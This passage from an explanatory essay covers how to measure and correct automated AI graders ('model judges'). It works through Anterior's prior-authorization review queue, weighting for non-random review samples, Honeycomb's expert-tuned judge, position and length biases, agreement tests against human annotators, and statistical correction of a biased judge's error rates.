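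But the patient already had a confirmed diagnosis. Lovejoy, a doctor, explains that "suspicious" implies the diagnosis is not yet confirmed, so the correct answer was no. An assertion that checked whether the cited scan existed would have passed this answer, and so would most readers without medical training. Some clinicians might have passed it too, if they read the guideline more loosely.

### Reviewing a fixed share of decisions

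Lovejoy assumes that a clinician can review about 100 answers a day. The volumes in the table are his illustrations, not measurements of Anterior's workload. The last column adds the number of errors that would go unreviewed if one decision in 1,000 were wrong and the team picked cases to review at random.

| Decisions per day | Share reviewed | Reviews per day | Clinicians needed | Errors missed per day |
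|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 50 | 95 |

At 100 reviews per clinician, 5,000 reviews a day would require 50 clinicians, more than Anterior's whole staff at the time. The number needed could be higher, because 100 reviews in an eight-hour day leaves less than five minutes for each. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) write that a clinical review can take "tens of minutes per case". At 20 minutes each, 5,000 reviews a day would occupy about 208 clinicians. Lovejoy's reviewers may be checking single guideline questions, which would take less time than a full case.

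He introduces the 50% share as a way to get "a good estimate" of performance, but precision depends on the number of reviews, not the share. If 5% of decisions are wrong, five clinicians doing 500 random reviews can measure that rate to within about 1.9 percentage points at any volume in the table. At the higher volumes, though, they can't find most of the individual errors. With 100,000 decisions a day and one error in 1,000, clinicians doing 500 random reviews a day would find an average of one error every two days, while about 100 occurred daily.

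### Grading answers before anyone has checked them

Anterior's solution is to have a second program grade each answer as it is produced. Lovejoy calls this reference-free evaluation because it doesn't require a human label or a known correct answer. The grader can be a model judge, a logic-based method of estimating confidence, or a combination. Grades range from high confidence that the answer is right to a judgment that it is wrong. A threshold then converts the grade into a predicted correct answer. For example, if the answer was to approve and its grade is very low, the prediction is that the case should have gone to a clinician.

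Anterior uses the predictions to estimate its performance on all its cases, including those nobody reviews. It combines the grades with the cost of the procedure, the risk of bias and previous error rates to order a queue for human review. Lovejoy doesn't give a formula, but a natural one would multiply the probability of an error by the harm it would do. An operation with a 5% chance of error would then rank above a blood test with a 20% chance if a mistake about the operation were more than four times as harmful.

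*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested a similar idea with enough capacity to review 20% of answers. Ranking answers by the risk of error alone left 60.5% of wrong answers unreviewed. Multiplying that risk by estimates of an error's impact and of how much a reviewer could do about it left 60.0%. By one measure, though, the second ranking left much less risk after review (0.72 against 0.88), which suggests that it caught different errors. The test used controlled types of error, and an insurer would have to estimate their impact for itself.

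Clinicians review the cases at the top of the queue. When they find an error, they write a critique, which Anterior turns into a reference answer for later tests. Anterior also compares the clinicians' verdicts with the grader's to find out how far it can trust the grades.

Once Anterior trusts the grader enough, the grader scores each answer before it goes to the customer. High-confidence answers are sent directly, while low-confidence ones go to other, possibly more expensive models, to an on-call clinician at Anterior, or to the insurer's own reviewers. Lovejoy says this has let fewer than ten clinical experts review tens of thousands of cases, while a competitor hired more than 800 nurses. He doesn't say how long the reviews took. At his rate of 100 cases a day each, nine people would need about 22 working days to review 20,000 cases.

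The system works only if the grader gives low grades to the answers that need review. A model judge could easily accept the brain-scan answer because the scan was consistent with multiple sclerosis, which is also why the first model gave that answer. The answer would then get a high grade and go out without review. This is why hamel.dev warns that choosing cases with a classifier favors problems the classifier can already detect.

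### Finding errors, measuring their rate and preventing harm

A team can review cases to find errors it can learn from, to estimate how often errors occur, or to stop errors from reaching patients and insurers. A prioritised queue is good for finding errors, but it gives a misleading error rate unless the team corrects for how it chose the cases.

Suppose the grader flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases as doubtful. Clinicians review 400 of the flagged cases, chosen at random, and find 80 errors. They also review 100 random cases from the other 9,000 and find one.

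| | Cases | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate in the sample | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 81 | 16.2% | 290 |

The raw error rate is 81 / 500, or 16.2%, because four-fifths of the reviews went to a tenth of the cases. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the probability that the team would choose that case:

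Estimated rate = (1 / N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of cases, πᵢ is the probability of reviewing case i, and yᵢ is 1 if reviewed case i has an error and 0 if it doesn't. Flagged cases had a 40% chance of review, so each of the 80 errors found among them counts as 2.5 errors. Unflagged cases had a 1 in 90 chance, so the one error found among them counts as 90. The estimated total is 80 × 2.5 + 90 = 290 errors, or 2.9% of all cases. With two groups, this is the same as the stratified estimate in the previous section.

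*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a program ranked translations from Pali by their risk of error. A panel of language models then labeled a sample of 3,000, which included extra cases from the high-risk end. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but after weighting to correct for the extra high-risk cases, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%, with an interval from 2.3% to 3.5%. The 500 translations ranked riskiest had a major-error rate of 28%, or about 140 errors. The estimated total for the collection was roughly 1,360, so about nine-tenths of the major errors were outside those 500.

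### What weighting cannot fix

The 2.9% estimate depends heavily on one error found in an unflagged case. If the clinicians had found none, the estimate would be 2.0%, and if they had found two, it would be 3.8%. The Wilson interval for 1 error in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, or 16 to 490 errors among the 9,000 unflagged cases. Even if the flagged rate were exactly 20%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 6.9%.

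Moving some reviews to the unflagged cases would make the estimate more precise, but the clinicians would find fewer errors. The next table compares ways to use 500 reviews if the true error rates are 20% and 1%. The 154 and 346 in the third row come from Neyman allocation, which divides the reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results.

| Reviews | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
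|---|---|---|
| 500 flagged | 100 | No estimate possible |
| 400 flagged, 100 unflagged | 81 | 0.92 points |
| 154 flagged, 346 unflagged | 34 | 0.58 points |
| 500 at random from all cases | 15 | 0.75 points |

Reviewing 400 flagged and 100 unflagged cases gives a worse estimate of the rate than reviewing a plain random sample. A team that wants to check flagged cases and also estimate the rate could spend most of its reviewers' time on the flagged queue and reserve a few hundred reviews a week for unflagged cases. The team can pool several days of unflagged reviews because the rate probably changes slowly.

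Weighting also requires that cases be selected at least partly at random. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that the weighted estimate is correct on average for any division into groups, as long as the team draws at least one case from each group and chooses randomly within it. A strict queue breaks this condition. If clinicians review only the 400 cases with the lowest grades, the other 600 flagged cases cannot be selected, and no weight can correct for that. The 20% would then apply only to the 400 reviewed cases.

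*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the labels alone establish about the overall error rate. In its insurance example, clinicians have found 81 errors and have not reviewed 9,500 cases. Those unreviewed cases could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 95.8%. A narrower range is justified only because the reviewed cases were selected at random.

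The grades don't have to be accurate probabilities. On one benchmark, Choi and colleagues found models whose stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by as much as 60 points, but confident answers were still right more often than doubtful ones. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions by its stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of the answers. The estimate was typically off by 2.5 points when the number of checks in each group was proportional to the group's size, and by about 2.8 with a simple random sample. Checking the same number of answers in every group raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because the high-confidence group contained most of the answers but received few of the checks.

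A team can also give each case its own probability of review, higher for doubtful cases, instead of sorting cases into groups. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a model's stated confidence to help set these probabilities, and the estimate remains unbiased even if the confidence is wrong. To use this method, Anterior would replace its strict queue with a random draw weighted by these probabilities.

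Preventing harm depends on when the review happens. Clinicians who find 81 errors after the answers have gone out can correct the records, but someone may already have had the scan. If they review before delivery, the error rate among the answers that go out unreviewed is

Remaining rate = overall rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of cases reviewed)

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives this formula and notes that, for a fixed number of reviews, catching more errors also lowers the error rate among the unreviewed decisions. The 500 reviews in the example catch 81 of an estimated 290 errors, or 28%, and leave an error rate of 2.2% among the unreviewed decisions. Reviewing all 1,000 flagged cases would catch 69% of the errors and leave a rate of 1.0%, assuming that the clinicians recognise every error. That would take ten clinicians at Lovejoy's rate, or 100 if the volume were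 100,000 decisions a day. Routing therefore reduces the staffing problem only if the grader flags a smaller share of cases as volume grows, or if other models or the insurer's staff handle most of the flagged cases.

### The company's accuracy figures

Lovejoy says Anterior's system agrees with human reviewers about as well as they agree with each other. A slide in AI Engineer's *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (2025), a write-up of the talk, gives the figures as 94% and 95%. These are the company's own numbers, and neither the talk nor the slide explains the sample or the calculation. With 100 cases, the Wilson interval for 94% would run from 88% to 97%. It also matters whether reviewers judged whole cases or single questions, since 94% on each of ten independent questions would leave only 54% of cases fully correct.

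Similar agreement rates can also come from different kinds of error. Two nurses may disagree mainly about borderline requests, while the system may make mistakes that any nurse would recognise. If the 94% came from cases at the top of the review queue, those cases were unusually doubtful, and the figure needs weighting like any other rate. For the same reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends checking an automated labeler on a sample drawn with known probabilities.

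The best later evidence also comes from Anterior. Selvaraj and colleagues at the company compared one fixed version of the system with registered nurses' decisions in 7,166 real cases under 27 guidelines.

| | Nurse approves | Nurse escalates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System approves | 2,901 | 230 | 3,131 |
| System escalates | 203 | 3,832 | 4,035 |
| Total | 3,104 | 4,062 | 7,166 |

The system and the nurses agreed on 6,733 cases, or 94.0%, the same figure as on the slide. Cohen's kappa is 0.88, so the agreement is far above chance. But the nurses would have escalated 230 of the 3,131 cases the system approved, or 7.3%. For an insurer that lets approvals take effect automatically, the 7.3% is more relevant than the 94%.

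The 7.3% may not apply to all of Anterior's approvals. The study includes only cases that went to human review, and the paper doesn't explain why they were sent there. If Anterior sent nurses its most doubtful cases, the rate for all approvals would be lower. The nurses used the same records and guidelines as the system, but the paper doesn't state whether they could also see its recommendation. Seeing it might have made them more likely to agree. Each case has only one nurse's decision, so the study can't confirm the 95% agreement between humans.

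The study was designed mainly to compare error rates between groups of patients. The rates differed by only half a point between women and men and between younger and older adults. Only 920 cases had a usable record of race or ethnicity. After the researchers adjusted for the guideline, the intervals for that comparison extended past the 5-point limit they had set, so they call the result inconclusive.

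Anterior has also published higher scores. Lovejoy cites an F1 score of nearly 96%, and KLAS's *Removing Inefficiencies During Prior Authorization Using an AI-Enabled Clinical Reasoning Engine* (2025), a case study by a health-technology research firm, reports "99.24% accuracy" at an insurer with 550,000 members. Slides by Anterior's chief of staff, Sultan (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, label the 99.24% as an F1 score too. F1 combines precision, here the share of the system's approvals that were right, with recall, the share of approvable requests that it approved:

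F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The slides give a precision of 100% and a recall of 98.44%, but no sample size. A system that approved 63 of 64 approvable requests would have that recall. If the test was that small, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be nearly 5%, by the rule of three, even with none found among the 63. In the study of 7,166 cases, precision was 92.7% and recall was 93.5%, which gives an F1 of 93.1%.

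The difference doesn't necessarily mean the system got worse. The insurer in the KLAS case study used it for a selected set of outpatient requests, many related to cancer screening. The system approved about 75% of them automatically, compared with 44% in the larger study. Anterior had also refined it with physicians and nurses from WNS-HealthHelp, the company that reviews requests for the insurer. Other insurers can't use a score from one set of requests to predict how the system will do on their own.

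HIT Consultant describes the 99.24% figure as "independently validated by KLAS Research", which published the case study as part of an annual award for partnerships between insurers, hospitals and technology companies. According to *Points of Light 2024* (Stewart and Wilford, 2024), KLAS validated that year's entries by interviewing representatives of the organisations involved, and *KLAS Points of Light 2026* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it did the same for the 2026 awards. Interviews can confirm that a customer believes a figure, but to confirm the figure itself, KLAS would have needed to sample cases and have its own clinicians review them.

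The consequences of a wrong recommendation also vary between Anterior's customers. At the insurer in the KLAS case study, approvals take effect within minutes. Under a later partnership with Stellarus, licensed clinicians make every final decision, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Anterior, Stellarus enter strategic partnership to speed up AI-driven prior authorizations*. A clinician there could catch a wrong approval like the one based on the brain scan, provided they checked the record instead of relying on the system's summary.

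## Building a model judge for a data-query assistant

The quality of a system like Anterior's depends on its automated grader. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an October 2024 guide on hamel.dev, Husain describes building a grader with Honeycomb, a company whose software helps engineers monitor their systems. Honeycomb's query assistant turns a plain English request into a database query.

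One request in the guide was "show me slowest trace". (At Honeycomb, a trace is the record of one request passing through a customer's software, not a session with an assistant.) The assistant's query calculated the longest duration without grouping the results by trace, so it would have shown how the maximum changed over time but not which trace was slowest. Another request, for counts per hour, produced a query covering only one hour (3,600 seconds). An assertion that checked only whether the queries were well formed would miss both faults.

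### An expert's critiques in the prompt

Phillip Carter, Honeycomb's expert, marked each query good or bad and wrote a critique explaining why. Husain prefers pass/fail verdicts to a scale from 1 to 5 because people interpret the scale differently and it is unclear what to do about a 3. The critique preserves detail that the verdict leaves out. In one of the guide's examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the customer to confirm. The response passes because the customer had requested the cancellation, but the critique records the missing confirmation. A team worried about accidental cancellations could make confirmation a separate pass/fail question.

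Husain put Carter's critiques into the judge's prompt. The prompt described the query language, gave guidelines, and showed three examples, each with a request, a query, a critique and a verdict. The judge had to write a critique of a new query before giving its verdict. According to Husain, most faulty judge prompts have poor examples. The examples lack critiques, have critiques that are too short, or leave out information the expert used, such as details about the customer.

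Husain then sent Carter a spreadsheet with the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter filled in his own, and Husain used the differences to revise the prompt by hand. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of queries. If the last round had covered 50 queries, 45 agreements would give a Wilson interval from 79% to 96%.

Carter noticed his inconsistent grading of edge cases while reading the judge's critiques, so some of the rise in agreement may have come from his grading moving closer to the judge's. To rule this out, an expert can label fresh queries before seeing the judge's verdicts. Husain would not consider Carter's change of mind a problem, since he thinks most of the benefit comes from making people look carefully at their data.

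### Why agreement alone can mislead

About half of the queries in Honeycomb's dataset were failures, which makes the 90% more informative than it would be for most products. Agreement depends on how common failures are:

Agreement = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × true negative rate

| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | Agreement, 50% failures | Agreement, 5% failures |
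|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Flags cautiously | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 94.3% |
| Flags freely | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 80.8% |

With 5% failures, the judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time but catches none of the failures, and it scores slightly higher than a judge that catches four-fifths of them. With 50% failures, its agreement drops to 50%, which makes it obvious that the judge is useless. But even in a balanced set, 90% agreement could come from a judge that passes every good query and misses a fifth of the bad ones.

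The 2024 guide recommends reporting precision and recall when failures are rare. Recall here is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common failures are. The cautious judge's precision is 94% on the balanced set but 46% when 5% of outputs are failures. The current guide on hamel.dev instead recommends the true positive and true negative rates, which don't depend directly on how many failures are in the test set.

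### Three sets of labels

Honeycomb's judge decided whether a whole query was good. The current guide recommends a separate judge for each failure mode, each with 100 to 200 labeled examples. For instance, one judge might check only whether an assistant transferred a customer to a human when policy required it. The input to each judge should include only the parts of the trace it needs, because irrelevant text can make its verdicts worse.

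The team divides the labels into three sets. Between 10% and 20% go into a training set, whose examples may appear in the prompt. Another 40% to 45% form a development set, which the team uses to find disagreements and revise the prompt. The rest form a test set, which the team does not use until it has finished making changes.

The test set is necessary because every revision fits the prompt more closely to the development examples, even if the prompt includes none of them. After many rounds, the judge may do well on those examples and poorly on new ones. A test score far below the development score suggests this has happened, though small samples can also produce such a gap. If the team then revises the prompt again, it needs a new test set for the next final check.

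The guide suggests 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the development and test sets. The minimum is therefore 120 labels, not counting any used in the prompt, so a team with 100 labels can't meet it. With 200 labels, the test set might contain 40 failures and 45 passes. If the judge catches 36 of the 40 failures, its true positive rate is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 77% to 96%.

Finding enough failures is often the hardest part. If 5% of traces contain the failure, a reviewer would have to read about 1,600 random traces to collect 80 examples for the development and test sets. Searching for likely failures is faster, but it tends to find obvious ones. A judge tested on those will seem to catch a larger share of failures than it would in ordinary use.

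The guide also allows an AI agent to revise the prompt automatically once the team has a specific failure and good labels. It recommends reading some disagreements first, because the fault may be a wrong label or missing information, which rewording the prompt can't fix.

### Position, length and a model's own text

A judge's mistakes matter more when they follow a pattern. *Skewed score* (2025) calls it an open question whether disagreements between judges and people are random or consistent. Suppose a team uses a judge to compare two versions of a product. If the judge has the same true positive and true negative rates on both, the measured difference in failure rates equals the true difference multiplied by (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1). With rates of 80% and 95%, a 10-point improvement appears as 7.5 points, but the better version still scores better. If the judge favours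 one version's style, the worse version can score better.

In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24%. One possible cause is that models read from left to right, so they process the second answer in the context of the first. Patterns in the training data may also contribute. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match. Honeycomb's judge didn't need this remedy because it graded one query at a time.

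Length bias probably comes from training on human preferences. Longer answers are often more thorough, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias by padding answers with reworded versions of points they contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. A team can run the same test on its own judge by adding repetition to outputs that the expert has already marked as failing.

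A judge may also prefer text written by its own underlying model. One proposed explanation is that a model's own phrasing is highly predictable to it, and it may rate predictable text more highly. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this preference but had too little data to confirm it. A judge may also repeat the misreading that produced the answer, as with the brain scan at Anterior.

All of those models are now obsolete, but the concerns remain. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing judges, responds to concerns including a preference for long answers, a preference for the judge's own text, and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Other work from 2026 reports that length and matching keywords still raise scores, and that reasoning in an answer can sway a judge even when the reasoning is wrong. These findings don't establish how large each bias is in the newest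 models, so a team has to measure the biases in its own judge.

According to Hamel.dev, using the same model for the product and the judge is usually fine, as long as the judge does well against human labels on a narrow question. This approach is reasonable for monitoring one product, but riskier for choosing between models. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time, and the judge, which runs on one of them, correctly passes 95% of the good outputs from each. If it catches 80% of the other model's failures but only 60% of its own model's, it will report failure rates of 12.5% and 10.5%, and its own model will seem better. A team can detect this bias by measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model.

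### A simple rubric compared with elaborate ones

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, gives evidence that model judges can do as well as some people. The researchers tested five ways of using a model to grade open-ended work, including school essays, answers about biology, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. They measured the average gap between the model's and the experts' scores, adjusted to make different scales comparable.

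Putting the whole rubric into one prompt was the simplest method and generally worked best. On the replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 9.8% with this method. The error rose to 23.5% when the researchers split the rubric into weighted criteria, 43.6% when a model rewrote the rubric, and 46.9% when a program called DSPy optimised the prompt. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy overfitted to the model-written answers it was tuned on, so its poor result is weak evidence against automatic tuning on real human labels.

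RAND's results don't necessarily contradict the advice to build one judge per failure mode, because the methods differ. RAND used weighted criteria to try to reproduce one overall score, while hamel.dev recommends asking separate questions, each with its own human labels. In its closest equivalent, RAND graded the items in a biology answer one by one and added up the results. This reduced the error for the three smaller models, from 26.3% to 15.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

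Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who were not experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded 48 biology answers each. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays, a statistically significant difference, and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, which was not significant. Grading with GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as grading by these assistants.

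The biology result depends on how the researchers accounted for differences between graders. Without adjustment, GPT-4.1's advantage was 5.3 points and statistically significant. With only three people per task, one unusually good or bad grader can change the result. Dev and colleagues call this part of the study a small pilot. They included no reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), and the newest model they tested was GPT-4.1, so current judges may do better.

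The study supports using a judge in place of non-experts who follow a written rubric, but it does not show that a judge can replace an expert like Carter, because it used the experts' scores as the standard for everyone else.

### Serious errors that a strong checker passed

*Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes* (Fox, 2026), a talk by a doctor who works on evaluation systems, reports a much less encouraging result. Fox built a checker like the best ones he had seen teams use and ran it on notes from three commercial AI scribes. The checker received the transcript, the note and a detailed rubric with examples of passes and failures, and separate code could compare the medical terms in the note and the transcript. The checker flagged a handful of notes and passed the rest, but one in five of the notes it passed contained a serious error, often an omission.

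The one-in-five figure is the share of passed notes that had a serious error, not the share of serious errors that the checker missed. If the checker flagged 10% of all notes, and every flag was correct, it missed serious errors in another 18% of all notes and caught 10 of every 28 bad notes, or 36%. If it correctly flagged 20%, it caught 56%. Fox says only that it flagged "a handful", so its true positive rate is unknown.

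Serious errors must also have been far more common in his notes than in those at UC Davis, where physicians found one in 5.3% of drafts before any correction. A checker that did better than chance could not leave a 20% error rate among the notes it passed if only 5.3% had errors to begin with. Fox may have used harder consultations or a broader definition of "serious". He does not say how many notes the checker passed, who judged the errors, or how they defined a serious one. His company, Composo, sells evaluation systems, so it benefits if people think ordinary checkers are inadequate.

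His explanation is still plausible. He describes two patients with blood in their urine whose notes both omit a recent holiday. One went to France, which hardly matters. The other went to Lake Malawi, where the water can carry the parasite that causes schistosomiasis, a likely explanation for the blood. Someone writing a rubric can tell a judge to look for important omissions, but cannot list in advance every detail that might be important.

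Fox stores experts' past verdicts and comments and, for each new note, retrieves the most relevant ones for the judge to read. This extends the Honeycomb method, which used the same three examples every time. He says the judge then performed much better on the same notes, but he gives no figures. A team that tries this should keep its test notes out of the stored examples, or the retrieved examples may include the answers.

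Fox's result is compatible with RAND's, because a judge's scores can be close to the experts' on average even if it misses a few errors that could harm a patient. A team checking clinical notes needs to know how many of those errors the judge catches, and the average gap between its scores and the experts' doesn't measure that.

### When a judge may replace a person

Even a carefully measured agreement rate is hard to interpret without a human baseline. If the judge agrees with Carter 90% of the time, that is excellent if another Honeycomb engineer would agree with him only 85% of the time, but poor if the engineer would agree 98% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to make this comparison, using at least three people and 50 to 100 labeled items.

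The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees better with the others. Suppose three engineers label 100 queries, and the test leaves out the first. The judge agrees better with the other two on 10 queries, the engineer does on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as the engineer on 85% of queries, and the engineer does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The judge wins against this engineer if the data show, at the usual 5% significance level, that

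judge's share > engineer's share − ε

The margin ε is the loss of quality the team will accept because model judges are cheaper than people. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives an example in which grading 10,000 responses costs $50,000 with people and $100 or less with a model. Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 20 percentage points when the humans were experts, 15 for trained graders, and 10 for crowd workers.

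In the example, the judge trails by 5 points, with a standard error of 5. It wins with a margin of 20 points, which puts it three standard errors inside the limit, but not with a margin of 10, which puts it only one inside. The test repeats this comparison for each person, corrects for the number of comparisons, and approves the judge if it wins against at least half of them. The margin is widest for experts because they cost the most, but errors often do the most harm in the work experts do, so a hospital would have good reason to choose a smaller margin.

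Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Nine of the datasets had at least one model that passed, in some cases only after they added examples to the prompt. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape, which supports testing each question separately. No model passed on data from MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time and the human experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. Even a good judge will have trouble passing when people disagree that much.

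When failures are rare, the basic test can also accept a judge that misses all of them. Suppose three people agree on all 100 outputs and find five failures. A judge that marks every output as a pass ties with each person on 95 outputs and loses on five. It trails by 5 points, so it passes the test with a margin of 10. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a team looking for rare failures should use it or check the true positive rate separately.

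*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that would reject this judge. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of graders. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. In the example, replacing one person with the judge that passes everything would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

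The new test also works when different people label different items, as is common in large projects. Omar and colleagues ran it on 18 models and 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each used the best of several prompting methods. These results are more recent than RAND's and cover many more tasks. They suggest that whether a judge can replace a person depends mainly on the task.

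Both tests need about three or more human labels per item, while Husain recommends relying on one expert. A team with one expert can measure the judge's error rates but can't compare them with a second person's. Calderon and colleagues also propose a variant for a single expert. Even if the judge passes one of these tests, its raw failure rate may still be inaccurate, so the team has to correct it with human labels.

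### Checking the judge again

A judge's error rates apply to a particular model, prompt, product and definition of failure. When the team changes the judge's model, it can run the new version on its saved test set and compare each verdict with the old version's, without collecting new labels. Some verdicts will change by chance, and running the old version twice shows how many to expect. Averaging several runs reduces this randomness but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

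The saved test set becomes less useful when the product or its users change. A new model in Honeycomb's assistant might write queries with subtler faults than the old one, and new customers might ask for things that the examples don't cover. The expert then has to label recent outputs. After criteria drift, the expert also has to relabel the old examples, or judgments that correctly apply the new standard will be counted as errors.

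Husain repeats the human review at regular intervals and whenever something important changes, such as the model. Hamel.dev now advises teams to expect weekly maintenance for a judge. It recommends reading 10 to 20 traces a week between full reviews, focusing on unusual ones.

A small weekly review can reveal new problems but is too small to measure the true positive rate precisely. If a team reads 15 random traces a week and 5% contain the failure, collecting 40 failures will take about a year. Even with 40 failures before a change and 40 after it, a fall in the true positive rate from 90% to 75% would be within the 95% margin of error, which is about 16 points. A team that depends on its judge to catch serious failures therefore has to keep searching for new examples, including among the outputs that the judge has passed.

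## Correcting a model judge that scored student discussion posts

Even a judge that a team checks regularly makes mistakes, and those mistakes affect every average computed from its scores. Arawjo gives an example in which such mistakes produced a convincing but false result. A researcher wants to know whether students write better discussion posts on some topics than on others. The 860 posts on four topics are too many to grade by hand, so the researcher has six language models score each post from 1 to 5 and averages their scores.

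This example's story is invented, but it uses real texts and scores. The "posts" are essays by American students learning English. Trained raters had scored all 860 essays for language proficiency, so the right answer is known.

The researcher takes the examples in the judges' prompts from other topics, and has two people grade 30 random posts per topic without knowing which topic each post came from. The judges' average score agrees with these grades with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66. This version of Cohen's kappa is for ordered scores and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. By a common convention, anything above 0.6 is "substantial agreement".

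Reassured, the researcher runs a standard test on the judges' 860 scores and gets a p-value of 0.00019. If the topics did not differ, a result at least this extreme would occur in about 2 of every 10,000 studies. The judges score posts about distance learning 0.17 points lower than posts about positive attitudes. But the trained raters' scores for the same 860 posts give a p-value of 0.47, and their averages for the four topics are all between 3.06 and 3.15.

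Arawjo chose these topics because the raters' averages were so close, and most of the judges were small or older models. The example therefore shows that careful researchers can be misled this way, but not how often it happens.

### How a judge creates a difference

On average, the judges scored posts about being busy 0.15 points higher than the raters did, and posts about distance learning 0.06 points lower. In any comparison of two groups,

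measured difference = true difference + difference in the judge's average error

For these two topics, the judges' errors alone create a gap of 0.21 points. A larger sample doesn't remove this gap but makes it look more convincing. If scores within a topic have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.12 with 50 posts per topic, and the gap is not significant. With 200 posts per topic, the standard error is 0.06, and the same gap is 3.5 standard errors.

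Kappa doesn't reveal the problem because it pools all the topics, and a shift of 0.15 on a five-point scale hardly changes the kappa score. In Arawjo's simulations of judges with built-in biases, higher agreement could even come with more false positives. For scores from 1 to 5, the false positive rate peaked at a weighted kappa of about 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99.

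This is probably because random errors make a bias less likely to produce a statistically significant difference. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, each group has 200 items, and the judge scores one group 0.2 points too high. If the judge's random errors also have a standard deviation of 1, its scores correlate with people's at about 0.7, and a test finds a false difference 29% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation of the errors to 0.3 raises the correlation to about 0.95 and the false positive rate to 48%.

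For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but some biased judges with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time. The rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, and judges without bias had a false positive rate of no more than 5%. High agreement therefore can't rule out a bias that differs between groups, although precision in itself doesn't make a judge more dangerous.

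The same kind of bias can hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's simulated examples, a developer instructs a program that gives feedback on practice job interviews to write more plainly. The judge favours long texts, and the new feedback is shorter. Over 60 sessions, the judge scores the plain version 0.08 points lower out of 25, which is no detectable difference. A correction based on 15 human grades per version puts the plain version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The improvement built into the simulation was 1.5 points.

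### Correcting with the judge's error rates

For pass/fail verdicts, a team can work backwards from the judge's true positive and true negative rates (TPR and TNR). The judge's flags consist of the failures it catches and its false alarms. If θ is the true failure rate,

flagged share = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If the judge flags 20% of outputs, and it correctly flags 90% of failures and correctly passes 90% of good outputs, the true failure rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. As a check, 1,000 outputs would include 125 failures, of which the judge would flag about 112. It would also flag about 88 of the 875 good outputs, for a total of 200.

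Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. They estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of judged outputs that people have also labeled, and include the uncertainty of both estimates in the confidence interval. With n judged outputs, and with b bad and g good outputs in the calibration set, the approximate variance, writing s for the flagged share, is

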